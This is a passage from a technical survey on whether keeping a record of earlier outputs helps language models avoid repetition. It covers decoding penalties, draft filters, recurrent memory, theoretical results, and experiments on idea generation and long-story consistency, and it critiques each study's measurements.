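A full transcript keeps everything a model has said, but the model can still repeat itself with that text in its context. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school maths contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. On one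 problem, the small model kept restating how to form a two-letter word and never stopped. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to the start of that final loop, it made substantial progress on the problem, so the difference came from how each model used the record.

A summary uses fewer tokens than the full responses and discards their original wording. This can help, because a note such as "has suggested two lentil recipes" names the idea without supplying sentences to copy. The list of used tactics in Zhan and colleagues' prompt was this kind of record. But a summary may leave out a detail that the model then repeats.

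### Recall and avoidance

Designers build most memory systems to retrieve relevant information. *Beyond Single-Turn* defines memory as mechanisms that preserve or reconstruct relevant information, including long prompts, summaries, external stores and state trackers. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, sort memory into implicit memory in the model's parameters, explicit memory in external stores that the system searches, and agentic memory that persists over long tasks. Their examples include an assistant that keeps track of a user's preferences and a medical system that keeps patient histories. Each system works if the right fact reaches the model at the right time.

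To avoid repetition, a system has to treat its past answers differently from the facts it has stored about the user. Suppose a cooking assistant has learned that a user is allergic to nuts and has already suggested lentil soup twice. Every later answer should take the allergy into account, but the earlier suggestions should make the assistant less likely to suggest lentil soup again. If the assistant searches its store for entries similar to a new request for a quick dinner, it will probably find both. Once the old soup recipe is in the context, it works as an example of how to answer, and the copying mechanisms behind self-reinforcement can act on it. Similarity search makes this worse because it usually retrieves answers to similar requests, which are the ones the model is most likely to give again.

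A rule for avoidance has to subtract for resemblance. In its simplest form, a system could score each possible response $r$ by

$$\text{score}(r) = \log p(r \mid h_t) - \lambda \max_{m \in M} \text{sim}(r, m)$$

where $M$ is the set of past responses, $\text{sim}$ is a similarity measure and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Take one draft with a log-probability of −10 and a similarity of 0.9 to an old response, and another with −12 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 5$ they score −14.5 and −14, so the system picks the fresher draft even though the model considers it less likely. A recall system may compute the same similarities, but it uses them to choose what enters the context, and no later step subtracts anything.

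An exclusion list puts old responses in the prompt and relies on an instruction to stop the model from repeating them, even though text in the context normally makes repetition more likely. One store can hold both facts about the user and the system's own suggestions if the system labels each entry, so that the facts go into the prompt as information and the suggestions go to a filter or penalty that discourages repetition.

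### Rejecting drafts that repeat the record

A filter leaves the model alone and checks its output. Google's Meena used one when it discarded candidate replies that shared a long word sequence with an earlier turn. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KunLunBaizeRAG*, describe a stricter one for a system that answers questions over several rounds of searching and thinking. It measures how much of a new answer $y_t$ is different from an old answer $y_k$ by comparing their sets of tokens $\mathcal{T}$:

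$$\text{Diff}(y_t, y_k) = 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{T}(y_t) \cap \mathcal{T}(y_k)|}{|\mathcal{T}(y_t)|}$$

Each new answer must differ by at least 25% from the previous answer, 50% from the one before that and 75% from the one three rounds back. If it does not, the system can substitute an alternative to which the model assigns more confidence. A separate counter blocks any answer that has come up too many times, for example four.

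The paper's worked example is a question about which country won a World Cup, with the host identified only by its president's 2018 election win. The correct answer is France, but the model's first four answers are "Russia", "Russia", "Russia (2018)" and "Russia (Host)". If each word counts as one token, the thresholds catch the exact repeat in the second round. "Russia (2018)" passes because half of its words are new, which is enough against both earlier answers. "Russia (Host)" fails only against the first round. In the fifth round the system blocks "Russia" and arrives at "France", but the counter can reach four only if it treats all the variants as one answer. The wording measure therefore also needs a rule that recognises the same answer in a different form.

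The example also depends on the repeated answer being wrong. If a model gives the correct answer twice, a filter that requires each answer to be different will reject the second one. KunLunBaizeRAG reduces this problem by choosing its final answer from all rounds, partly by confidence. Its reported average gain of 14.82% in exact matches comes from the whole system, including its new search methods and training, so it can't be attributed to the filter alone.

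Rejecting a draft does not change what the model is likely to say next. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time needs ten attempts on average to produce a different one, and under greedy decoding an unchanged prompt produces the same draft every time. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a reasoning model from Huawei that addresses this by changing the prompt. During generation, the system compares sets of nearby n-grams using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It checks only nearby text because comparing every n-gram with all earlier ones takes time that grows with the square of the length. When it detects repetition, it modifies the guiding text that the model reads before continuing.

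### Avoidance Decoding

A similarity penalty applies earlier than a filter, while the model is choosing tokens. Park, Yang and Jung (2025) developed such a penalty in *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* to write many different stories from one prompt. The system stores every finished story. For each new token, it measures how similar each of the model's most likely candidates would make the new story to the stored ones.

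It measures closeness in two ways. The concept penalty uses the hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes for a token just before producing logits. It takes the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's hidden state and that of any token in an old story. The narrative penalty uses Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, to compare the whole new story so far, including the candidate, with the old story. The system mixes them with a weight $\gamma$:

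$$s_i(v) = \gamma \, s_i^{\text{concept}}(v) + (1-\gamma) \, s_i^{\text{narrative}}(v)$$

Here $v$ is the candidate token and $i$ is the old story. The final score is

$$F(v) = (1-\alpha)\, p(v) - \alpha \beta \max_i s_i(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's score for the token, $\beta$ is 2, and an earlier method sets $\alpha$ at each step. The system always takes the candidate with the highest $F$, so all the variety comes from the record and none from random sampling. Using the maximum over old stories, and not the sum, keeps the penalty from growing with every story added.

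According to the description, the concept penalty matters most at the start, when the story so far is too short for a useful embedding, and the narrative penalty counts for more after about 25 tokens. Suppose the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6 and "raining" 0.2, an old story was set on a sunny evening, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The concept similarities are 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, and the narrative similarities are 0.50 and 0.49. At the start, with $\gamma$ near 1, "sunny" scores 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and "raining" scores 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so "raining" is chosen. Later, with $\gamma$ at 0.5, the scores are −0.40 and −0.445, so "sunny", the word the model rated more probable, is chosen.

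In the published formula, $\gamma$ rises over time, which would do the reverse. This is probably a sign error. Park and colleagues found that moving the switch later made stories more diverse but also more broken, as applying the concept penalty for longer should.

They tested the method on four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, generating 15 stories of 200 tokens for each of 20 prompts. For the rival methods, the prompt included all the earlier stories and an instruction to write something that did not resemble them. The table gives automatic scores for Mistral 7B on one set of prompts, and ratings from seven people who read the last five stories in each set of stories.

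| Method | Similarity in meaning (lower is more varied) | Diversity score from an AI judge | Human rating: diversity (1–5) | Human rating: intact text (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 50.5 | 22.6 | 3.38 | 3.94 |
| Nucleus sampling | 47.2 | 23.3 | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| Diverse beam search | 58.8 | 25.3 | 2.95 | 3.88 |
| Contrastive search | 66.2 | 17.6 | 1.10 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 22.3 | 2.62 | 4.00 |
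| Concept penalty only | 25.3 | 69.8 | 3.33 | 2.24 |
| Narrative penalty only | 71.4 | 25.3 | 1.43 | 4.06 |
| Avoidance Decoding | 27.6 | 65.4 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The AI judge scored the method 2.6 times as high as its best rival. The gain is mostly in meaning, since nucleus sampling did slightly better on ROUGE-L, which compares wording (10.8 against 12.6). The similarity score and the narrative penalty both use Sentence-BERT, but that overlap can't explain the result, because the concept penalty alone did better on the score without using Sentence-BERT. The narrative penalty did little by itself, because one more token hardly changes the embedding of a whole passage, which makes the penalty nearly the same for every candidate.

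The human ratings are much less favourable to Avoidance Decoding than the AI judge's. It scored 3.48 for diversity, against 3.38 for top-k sampling. With about 21 ratings per method and a standard deviation above 1, that gap could easily be due to chance. Readers found Avoidance Decoding's text clearly less intact. They rated it higher for creativity (3.71 against 3.38), though that gap is also small. The AI judge's instructions encouraged it to credit surface differences, which may explain part of the disagreement.

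Every competing method used the exclusion list, so the experiment can't show whether the list raised or lowered similarity. But a list may not be enough to prevent repetition. Contrastive search, which does not sample at random, had a ROUGE-L of 66 between stories despite the instruction to write something different.

As the record grew, the model had more old stories to avoid, so the text gradually broke down and generation took longer. Park and colleagues suggest keeping only a fixed number of recent stories, which would let the model return to older ones. Like DRY, the method is unavailable to anyone who receives only finished text, because it needs the network's hidden states.

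### Memory inside the network

A recurrent network reads text in order and uses each token to update a fixed-size state, which it keeps instead of the full text. Hybrid models combine such a state with attention. The state is a kind of record and takes up no extra context, but it could prevent repetition only if it held the right information.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the recurrent state holds in two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a passage, then kept either its attention cache (the stored data that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens) or its recurrent state, and asked a question. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an item. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero. An instruction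 to answer in a particular language mostly survived in the recurrent state but had almost no effect through the cache alone.

When the passage was a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the recurrent state wrongly reported that "sleep" had been on it. After "sunflower" and "moonlight", it reported "sunlight". A system that relied on such a state to avoid repeating ideas would probably avoid things it had never said and be unable to identify the exact sentences it had said. The state also carries persona and tone, which could make the style of later responses more uniform. Both points are inferences, because Afendulev and colleagues did not measure repetition. Their tests also removed one memory, which puts the model in an unnatural condition. They partly addressed this by combining the cache from one passage with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the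 answer took its fact from the cache and its language from the state.

Few studies directly test whether such networks repeat less. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) compares a 194-million-parameter network with a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on the same text with the same budget. The new network combines a fading recurrent state with attention over the last 256 tokens. It repeated fewer 4-grams than GPT-2 under top-k sampling at a temperature of 0.7, but more under a sampling rule that adjusts to the model's uncertainty. The recurrent state is unlikely to explain any reduction in repetition over long stretches, because its traces lose half their strength every 8 to 13 tokens, and less than half a percent remains after a 100-token reply.

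Vera Zúñiga's two-token test, which included an RWKV and a Mamba model, can't settle the question either. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) examines how the mix of attention and recurrent layers affects language modelling and recall, not repetition.

Another approach updates the network's weights while it runs. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model takes a training step on its own output each time it has produced enough tokens to fill a batch. Training on a text normally makes that text more probable, so this kind of memory could encourage repetition. The researchers gave their models 8,000 tokens from books, had them write 8,000 more, and used another model, Qwen-3-8B, to score how predictable the result was. The text was more predictable than a standard transformer's, but loops are also very predictable, so this is not evidence against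 repetition. The researchers also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable, but did not count repeats.

*LoopGuard* (2026) intervenes in the attention cache of a model that is already looping. The paper's attention maps show many heads fixed on a small repeated stretch at the end of the text. If that pattern is general, a looping model uses only the last few copies of the repeated text, even though it has access to its whole record.

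### What a generator without a record can and cannot do

In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case of a generator that keeps no record. They analyse a game in which an adversary picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. The generator responds after each string and succeeds if, from some point on, every response is a string from the language that the adversary has not yet shown.

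A generator without memory is a fixed function of the latest string. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no such function can succeed in any language if it must answer with a single string. Suppose the language is the even numbers and the generator always adds 2. The adversary shows 4, 2, 8, 6, 12, 10, and so on. After 2, the generator answers 4, which has already appeared, and after 6 it answers 8, which has too. It fails every second time, although the adversary never repeats a number. The same strategy works against any fixed function, because the adversary can always show the answer before the string that prompts it.

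A generator that may answer with an infinite set of strings does not need memory. For every countable collection of languages, some memoryless generator succeeds as long as the adversary shows each string only finitely often. At any moment the adversary has shown only finitely many strings, so an infinite set of valid strings always contains new ones.

In this game, a generator must avoid repeating the adversary's examples, but it can repeat its own answers. A generator with perfect memory could answer 1,000,000 in every round until the adversary showed that number. The generator that adds 2 fails the game but never gives the same answer twice, because its inputs keep changing. If it received the same input every time, it would always give the same answer. A model under greedy decoding is in the same position when it gets the same request in a hundred fresh calls. The theorem covers only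 fixed functions, so it does not rule out random sampling, which produces different answers but cannot check them against earlier ones.

Which examples a generator remembers can matter more than how many. Kleinberg and colleagues studied generators that answer with sets, and asked how much of the target language such a generator can guarantee to cover at infinitely many points in the game. For the hardest collection of five languages, a generator without memory can guarantee one sixth. Remembering any number of the most recent examples does not improve this, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative strings between the useful ones. Remembering one example that the generator chooses itself raises the guarantee to one third, and remembering three raises it to the whole language.

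A generator that remembers only its own last output can in effect have full memory. Strings can be arbitrarily long, so the generator can choose one that encodes the entire history and decode it in the next round. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as a loophole in the formal model. In a real conversation, the last response also has to be useful to the user, which leaves little room to encode the history.

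*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures memory in bits and considers languages that a simple machine with $s$ internal states can recognise. With memory that grows only polynomially with $s$ and the alphabet size, a generator can eventually produce every valid string longer than $2s-2$ symbols. Producing nearly all the shorter ones takes memory that grows exponentially with $s$. In this setting, a generator with too little memory misses some short strings but is never forced to produce invalid ones.

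A record can also mislead a generator if it does not mark which strings the generator produced. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) let the adversary mix the generator's own past outputs, including invalid ones, into the examples. For any countable collection of languages, a generator can still succeed eventually, but it can lose the stronger guarantee that the number of examples it needs depends only on the target language and not on the order in which they arrive. Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output can fail, because if the generator has already guessed many valid strings, the adversary can show it little else, and it will learn almost nothing new. For the strictest form of the game, Racca and colleagues restrict what the generator may output early on, so that its own guesses cannot take the place of new evidence.

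## Does a record help when a model must produce many items or a long text?

A record of earlier output could help a program that writes a thousand slogans in separate calls or a novel one chapter at a time, but researchers have measured its effect differently for each. They have counted duplicates in lists of items but mostly contradictions in stories, and a record could reduce contradictions without making the text less repetitive.

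### Showing a model its earlier answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different answers a model gives when it receives the same request in ten fresh conversations. The researchers used 1,100 prompts with many acceptable answers, writing 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and taking the rest from real ChatGPT conversations. Two answers count as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so a story with the same plot and new names does not count as new. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on them. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 further pairs (the paper's appendix gives 71%), so the counts are approximate.

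GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers in ten responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses that the researchers printed, while eight people named eight different cars. Larger models tended to vary less. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave 6.7 different answers in ten, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion gave 3.2.

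Variety is worth little if the extra answers are bad, so Zhang and colleagues also compute a score that credits an answer only when it is new:

$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is its quality on a scale of 1 to 10, and $p$, set to 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4. The small Llama scored only 2.8 despite its variety, presumably because many of its answers were poor.

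They then tried four ways of getting eight answers to each of their own 100 prompts from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Compared with plain fresh calls, rewording the prompt each time helped only slightly, and so did a standing instruction to give every user a novel answer. When they instead kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models gave about as many different answers as eight human writers. The models could evidently produce other answers but rarely did so in fresh calls.

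This result favours a record, but it has limits. The successful method showed the model its earlier answers and asked it to differ, and no condition showed the answers without the request. The human writers all worked or studied at one institution, so they probably varied less than a broader group would. Eight answers also fit easily in a prompt, while a thousand product ideas are harder to resend with every call.

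Not every user wants variety. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person asked repeatedly for the best car will usually give the same answer, and medical or legal users may need a model to do the same.

### A record for a thousand items

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, built a system for generating longer lists, intended as training data for other models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for ideas in 200 batches of five, with a separate call for each batch. The three tasks were sustainable packaging concepts, exam questions for introductory biology and computer science, and creative writing prompts.

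In Dynamic Context Evolution, the model labels every idea in a batch with its guess at the probability that another model would suggest it, and the program discards ideas labelled 0.10 or higher. The program then rejects any remaining idea whose embedding similarity to a stored idea exceeds 0.85. It stores the rest and uses the stored ideas to write the next prompt.

That prompt lists the ten most recently accepted ideas as things to avoid, five ideas from the most crowded parts of the store, and the number of ideas in each category. It also carries one of four instructions, in rotation:

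- Fill the categories that have the fewest ideas.
- Find an assumption that recent ideas share and reverse it.
- Imagine a designer from another industry, such as aerospace.
- Obey an extreme constraint, such as costing nothing to produce.

The first 80 batches push the model to explore widely, and the other 120 to fill gaps. Unlike Avoidance Decoding, the system needs only ordinary API calls, which cost about $0.50 per 1,000 candidate ideas.

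Lingo and Chhajer measured repetition as the share of ideas from the last 50 batches that had a similarity above 0.85 to an idea from the first 50 batches. The table shows this share and the share of candidates that the similarity filter rejected during generation. Each row comes from a single run of each method.

| Job and model | Late near-duplicates, no memory | Late near-duplicates, full system | Filter rejections, same prompt every time | Filter rejections, prompt built from the store |
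|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging, GPT-5-mini | 4.0% | 0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Exam questions, GPT-5-mini | 34.0% | 0% | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Writing prompts, GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 0% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Packaging, Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 30.1% | 11.0% |

Lingo and Chhajer ran the packaging job with three random seeds. Without memory, an average of 5.6% of late ideas were near-duplicates, and none were with the full system.

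### Why 0% is nearly guaranteed

The filter and the measure use the same embedding model and the same cut-off. The filter rejects any idea with a similarity above 0.85 to a stored one, so the final list cannot contain the pairs that the measure counts. Every version with the filter scored 0%, including one that used the same prompt throughout. A simple alternative that pooled the output of three ordinary runs and then deleted the duplicates also scored 0%.

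In a fairer test, Lingo and Chhajer built the prompts from the record but did not filter out any ideas. Of 250 late packaging ideas, 7 (2.8%) were near-duplicates, compared with 10 (4.0%) without memory in the same seed. When they kept the filter but raised its cut-off to 0.95, it removed one idea in the whole run, and 2.5% of late ideas were near-duplicates. These counts are too small to tell whether the prompts had an effect or the differences were luck.

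They also recomputed the packaging result with a second embedding model, MiniLM, and again found no near-duplicates with the full system. But even without any memory, MiniLM classed only two of 250 late ideas (0.8%) as near-duplicates, so the system had almost nothing to remove. The measured rate of near-duplicates therefore depends heavily on the embedding model. The original duplicates may still have been real, because a cut-off of 0.85 can be stricter in one model than in another.

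The 34% figure for exam questions is the most striking, but it comes from one seed and one embedding model. Introductory exam questions share a format and a small set of topics, so two questions about cell division may get similar embeddings even if they test different knowledge. Human ratings of a sample of flagged pairs would help show how many were real repeats.

### Diversity scores and missing baselines

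Near-duplicates are an extreme form of repetition, so Lingo and Chhajer also wanted a measure of whether new ideas kept covering new ground. For each batch of $n$ accepted ideas, they calculate

$$\text{EDV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-P_i)\,\min_{j \in M}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\bigr)$$

where $P_i$ is the model's own guess at how predictable idea $i$ is, and the second factor is the distance to the closest idea in the store $M$. An idea scores well only if the model considers it unusual and it is far from everything stored. An idea with $P_i = 0.05$ at a distance of 0.3 scores 0.285. The headline figure is the last batch's score as a share of the first batch's.

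This share averaged 23.6% with the full system and 20.4% without memory, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.50). The paper used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with only three pairs of runs, so no difference could have been significant. The filter alone reached 26.1% in its single run. With the second embedding model, the share was higher without memory (32.7%) than with the full system (28.7%).

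Counts of idea clusters are also inconclusive. When a clustering program required at least five ideas per cluster, it found an average of 17.7 clusters with the full system and 11.0 without memory. When it required only three, it found 19.7 with the full system and 32.7 without memory. Lingo and Chhajer suggest that the smaller minimum splits repetitive output into many small groups. If they are right, repetition can raise the cluster count, which makes it hard to rely on as a measure of breadth.

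From the published counts, the obviousness filter appears to have removed no candidates at its default setting. In the full packaging run, 950 of 1,000 candidates survived, and the similarity filter's 5.0% rejection rate accounts for the other 50. The counts for exam questions and for Claude Haiku add up the same way. Yet Lingo and Chhajer found that the 0.10 cut-off would have removed 852 of 1,000 ideas from the plain prompt. This is probably because the prompt in the filtered runs tells the model to aim for probabilities below 0.10, and the model may simply have written smaller numbers. The probability labels were also almost unrelated to how typical an idea was, with a correlation of −0.065 between an idea's label and its distance from the centre of all the ideas.

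Lingo and Chhajer planned to compare their system with higher temperatures and with nucleus sampling, the cheapest ways to get more variety. But OpenAI's interface did not let them change these settings for GPT-5-mini, and they report no such comparison for Claude Haiku 4.5. A higher temperature might have achieved part of the gain at no extra cost.

### Fewer duplicates at the source

The filter rejections are better evidence because only the prompt differs between the last two columns of the table. The model, filter and embedding are the same. If the prompt had no effect, the filter would have rejected about as many candidates in both cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rejected 301 of 1,000 candidates under the unchanging prompt and 110 under the prompts built from the store. Rejections fell by about half for exam questions and writing prompts. For packaging ideas from GPT-5-mini, they fell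 from 57 to 50, which could be chance.

The steered prompts therefore led the model to generate fewer duplicates, which the filter alone cannot do. At these rates, a user who needs 1,000 accepted ideas from Claude Haiku would generate about 1,430 candidates without steering and 1,120 with it. The saving is trivial at these prices, but it would matter with an expensive model or if people had to review the candidates.

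It is unclear how much of this comes from the record, because the prompts changed in other ways too. Two of the four rotating instructions don't depend on the record, and they had the highest acceptance rates, at 98% for extreme constraints and 97% for designers from other industries. The two that use the record had lower rates, at 94% for reversing assumptions and 91% for filling sparse categories. Filling gaps may be harder, but the model had also given 707 different category names to 950 ideas, so almost every category looked sparse and the instruction gave little guidance.

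All four kinds of batch also listed recent ideas to avoid, so comparing them cannot show what effect the list had. Testing that would require a run that rotated the instructions without showing any earlier ideas. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides part of the answer, because showing earlier answers had a large effect there while rewording the prompt had little.

Lingo and Chhajer tested whether more varied items are more useful by training text classifiers on each method's output and scoring them on a 0–100 scale called F1. On packaging ideas, the full system's data scored 30.5 and the plain prompt's scored 15.2. On exam questions, the full system's data scored 1.2 and the plain prompt's scored 33.2. The full system's low score seems to be mainly due to size, because few categories had enough examples left to train on. With a filter cut-off of 0.90 and only five categories, its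 score rose to 44.9. The scores cannot fairly rank the methods, because each classifier was tested on examples from its own method's output. A repetitive set makes an easier test, since the training data contains near-copies of the test items.

Sometimes a filter removes repeats that belong in the text. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) separates text that a model copies from its context from text that it generates again for different patients. A hospital can remove the copies without losing information by storing each passage once and linking to it. Removing the regenerated text also discards valid repeats, such as the same correct advice for two patients with the same condition.

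### Records for long stories

The writer of a long story needs a record to remember earlier events, such as a character losing an arm in chapter 3, and to avoid describing them again as if they were new. Most research has concentrated on remembering events. Three kinds of record are common.

A rolling summary is the simplest record. After each chapter, the model rewrites one description of the story so far, and the next chapter's prompt contains that description instead of the earlier text. A knowledge graph stores the story as links between people, things and places, such as "Mara has the key", and a program looks up the links that seem relevant to the next chapter. Narrative state tracking keeps separate labelled entries, which the model can add, replace or close one at a time.

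*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) compared these records on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The paper's own system, NSTAgent, writes a fixed outline, then writes each chapter from that outline and a state containing a snapshot of each character, a list of past events, and a list of unresolved plot points, such as a clue that needs explaining. After each chapter, the model submits one update that overwrites changed snapshots, adds new events and closes the plot points it has resolved.

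The prompt contains none of the earlier prose, but the model can search or reread old chapters. In one 100,000-word story, the final state listed 17 characters, 153 events and six open promises in about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length.

The main measure is contradictions per 10,000 words. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the whole story but reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. Wan and Chen added this restriction because the number of errors a judge lists grows much more slowly than the story. In an earlier trial, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and only 9.3 in 100,000-word stories. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer.

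| Method | Record | Contradictions per 10,000 words, 10,000-word stories | Same, 100,000-word stories | Cost per story, 10,000 words | Cost per story, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | None, one call | 9.3 | – | $0.02 | – |
| StoryWriter | Compressed history | 11.8 | – | $0.07 | – |
| DOME | Knowledge graph | 16.8 | – | $0.76 | – |
| Rolling summary | One text, rewritten each chapter | 9.2 | 11.8 | $0.19 | $1.39 |
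| NSTAgent | Labelled entries | 6.4 | 7.2 | $0.17 | $1.32 |

Wan and Chen ran DOME on only 20 of the 100 prompts because it was expensive. DOME made about 3,500 model calls to write 10,000 words, compared with 68 for NSTAgent, and DOME's stories were the least consistent. NSTAgent costs about as much as a rolling summary, but only with the discount that providers give for text they have recently processed. Without that discount, a 100,000-word story would cost $2.28 with NSTAgent.

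The advantage of labelled entries grows with the length of the text. With a stronger writer, GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary and the state did about equally well at 10,000 words (6.7 and 6.8 contradictions), but at 100,000 words the summary had 9.4 contradictions and the state had 7.2. Apparently a strong model can fit what matters from a short story into a summary, but not from a long one.

The search tools and the state each reduced contradictions. On 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the state it had 9.4, even though the model reread and searched old chapters far more often. Without the tools it had 9.8, and the rolling summary had 10.9.

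The absolute numbers of contradictions are probably too high. Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in finished stories, and the judge found all of them, even when the two halves were about 100,000 words apart. But it also reported a contradiction of the expected kind in a quarter of the control passages, which contained none, and it typically counted one planted error in about four categories. The comparison between methods should be more reliable, since the same judge read the stories from every method.

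### Contradictions and repetition in stories

None of these figures measure repetition. Wan and Chen acknowledge that their error density does not capture repeated phrasing or a flattening of style, and they used no human readers. The same judge rated the stories' writing quality slightly higher with the state than with the summary (9.2 and 9.0 out of 10 at 100,000 words), but the marking criteria vary by prompt, so it is unclear how far they penalise repetition.

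One of their case studies involves something close to repetition. In a fantasy story, a hero carries a stone that sings whenever he meets another of the chosen heroes. It sings in chapters 2 and 3. As the model rewrote its summary after each chapter, it changed the singing to pulsing and humming, and before chapter 8 it wrote that the stone had never sung for him. In chapter 8, the model then wrote that the stone was singing for the first time since an earlier event, so a reader would have met the same revelation again as if it were new. NSTAgent instead stored each occasion as a separate event, so later prompts still contained them.

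The judge caught this only because the chapter contradicted the earlier ones. If chapter 8 had described the stone's song much as chapter 2 did, without claiming it was the first, the scene would have been repetitive but consistent. A story in which every chapter ends with the hero staring at the horizon would also count as error-free.

Narrative state tracking may not reduce repeated wording, because the state records what happened in the story but not how the story described it. Leaving the earlier prose out of the prompt gives the copying mechanisms behind self-reinforcement less text to act on. But the prompt then also lacks any record of, for example, a simile the model used six chapters ago. Like a model answering the same request in fresh calls, it could repeat the same phrases in every chapter. Wan and Chen's stories would allow a direct test, for example by counting the four-word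 sequences that recur across chapters with each kind of record.

A record can also preserve mistakes. In one horror story, NSTAgent called a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane in a later one. The model recorded the new name in the state and kept using it. The system doesn't check new entries against the earlier text, and the writer rarely used its tool for correcting errors.

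### Other story systems

NarraWorld, the system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), uses a graph with four views: facts about the world, what each character believes, unresolved plot developments and possible continuations. If one character moves a key while another is away, the graph holds both the new location and the absent character's outdated belief. Before the system writes a passage, a planning step identifies which records that passage needs.

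The researchers compared NarraWorld with other memory systems and with giving the model the full text of the story so far, using GPT-5 as the writer. On 200 stories, NarraWorld had 0.185 errors per 10,000 words and the full text had 0.200, while Graphiti, a general-purpose graph memory, had 0.385. These rates are far below Wan and Chen's because the judge's instructions and the method of counting errors differ between the two studies. Human readers found almost no difference between NarraWorld and the full text (0.095 and 0.096). The worst result, 1.35, came from a prompt with only an outline, a rolling summary and the preceding passage.

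On stories of at least 40,000 words, a judge model gave NarraWorld 90 out of 100 for overall quality and the full text 85. Human readers gave them 84.5 and 80.1. The judge's scores differed more for style and creativity, at 89 and 79. A repetitive story would probably lose marks there, but so would a dull or clumsy one, so the score cannot show that NarraWorld's stories were less repetitive.

Keeping a knowledge graph doesn't always lead to fewer errors than keeping no record. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested DOME, which uses a knowledge graph, on 20 stories of about 3,000 words for each writing model. With Qwen3.5-Plus, DOME made 0.85 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.17 for direct writing. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME made fewer errors than direct writing, 0.70 compared with 1.07.

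At this length, the Qwen figures work out to roughly six errors versus one across all 20 stories, so the ranking depends on a few mistakes. Li and colleagues' own system checks each new scene against a record of fixed rules and changing events, then rewrites only the sentences that conflict with it. With both models, it made fewer errors than direct writing. Li and colleagues measured only consistency.

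*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) tested a record of a story by using it to answer questions about finished books, not to write new text. The record is a graph that tracks who knows each secret, when the reader learned it and whether the story has resolved what it set up. On 176 questions that needed evidence from at least two chapters, a model answered 90% correctly when the system selected the relevant part of the graph for each question. It answered 57% correctly with Graphiti and 36% when it received a size-limited dump of the current state without any selection.

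A model that could check whether a secret had already been revealed might avoid revealing it twice, but Saifullah and colleagues did not have a model write new chapters from the graph.

The system in *Long Story Generation via Knowledge Graph and Literary Theory* (Shi, Huang and Feng, 2025) uses the record to detect repetition. It keeps the two most recent pieces of the story's outline and computes the cosine similarity between them. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system treats the plot as stalled. It then adds an obstacle to a graph of the characters and the hero's goal, and uses that to write a twist. Otherwise it continues the outline normally.

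Readers called the resulting stories interesting more often than those from three earlier systems, by 74% to 43% in the closest comparison. The system also differed from the earlier ones in many other ways, including a simulated reader that gave feedback, and Shi and colleagues did not measure repetition. Their check would miss a plot that alternates between two situations, such as capture and escape, because each piece of outline would differ from the one before it.

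### Records for long reports

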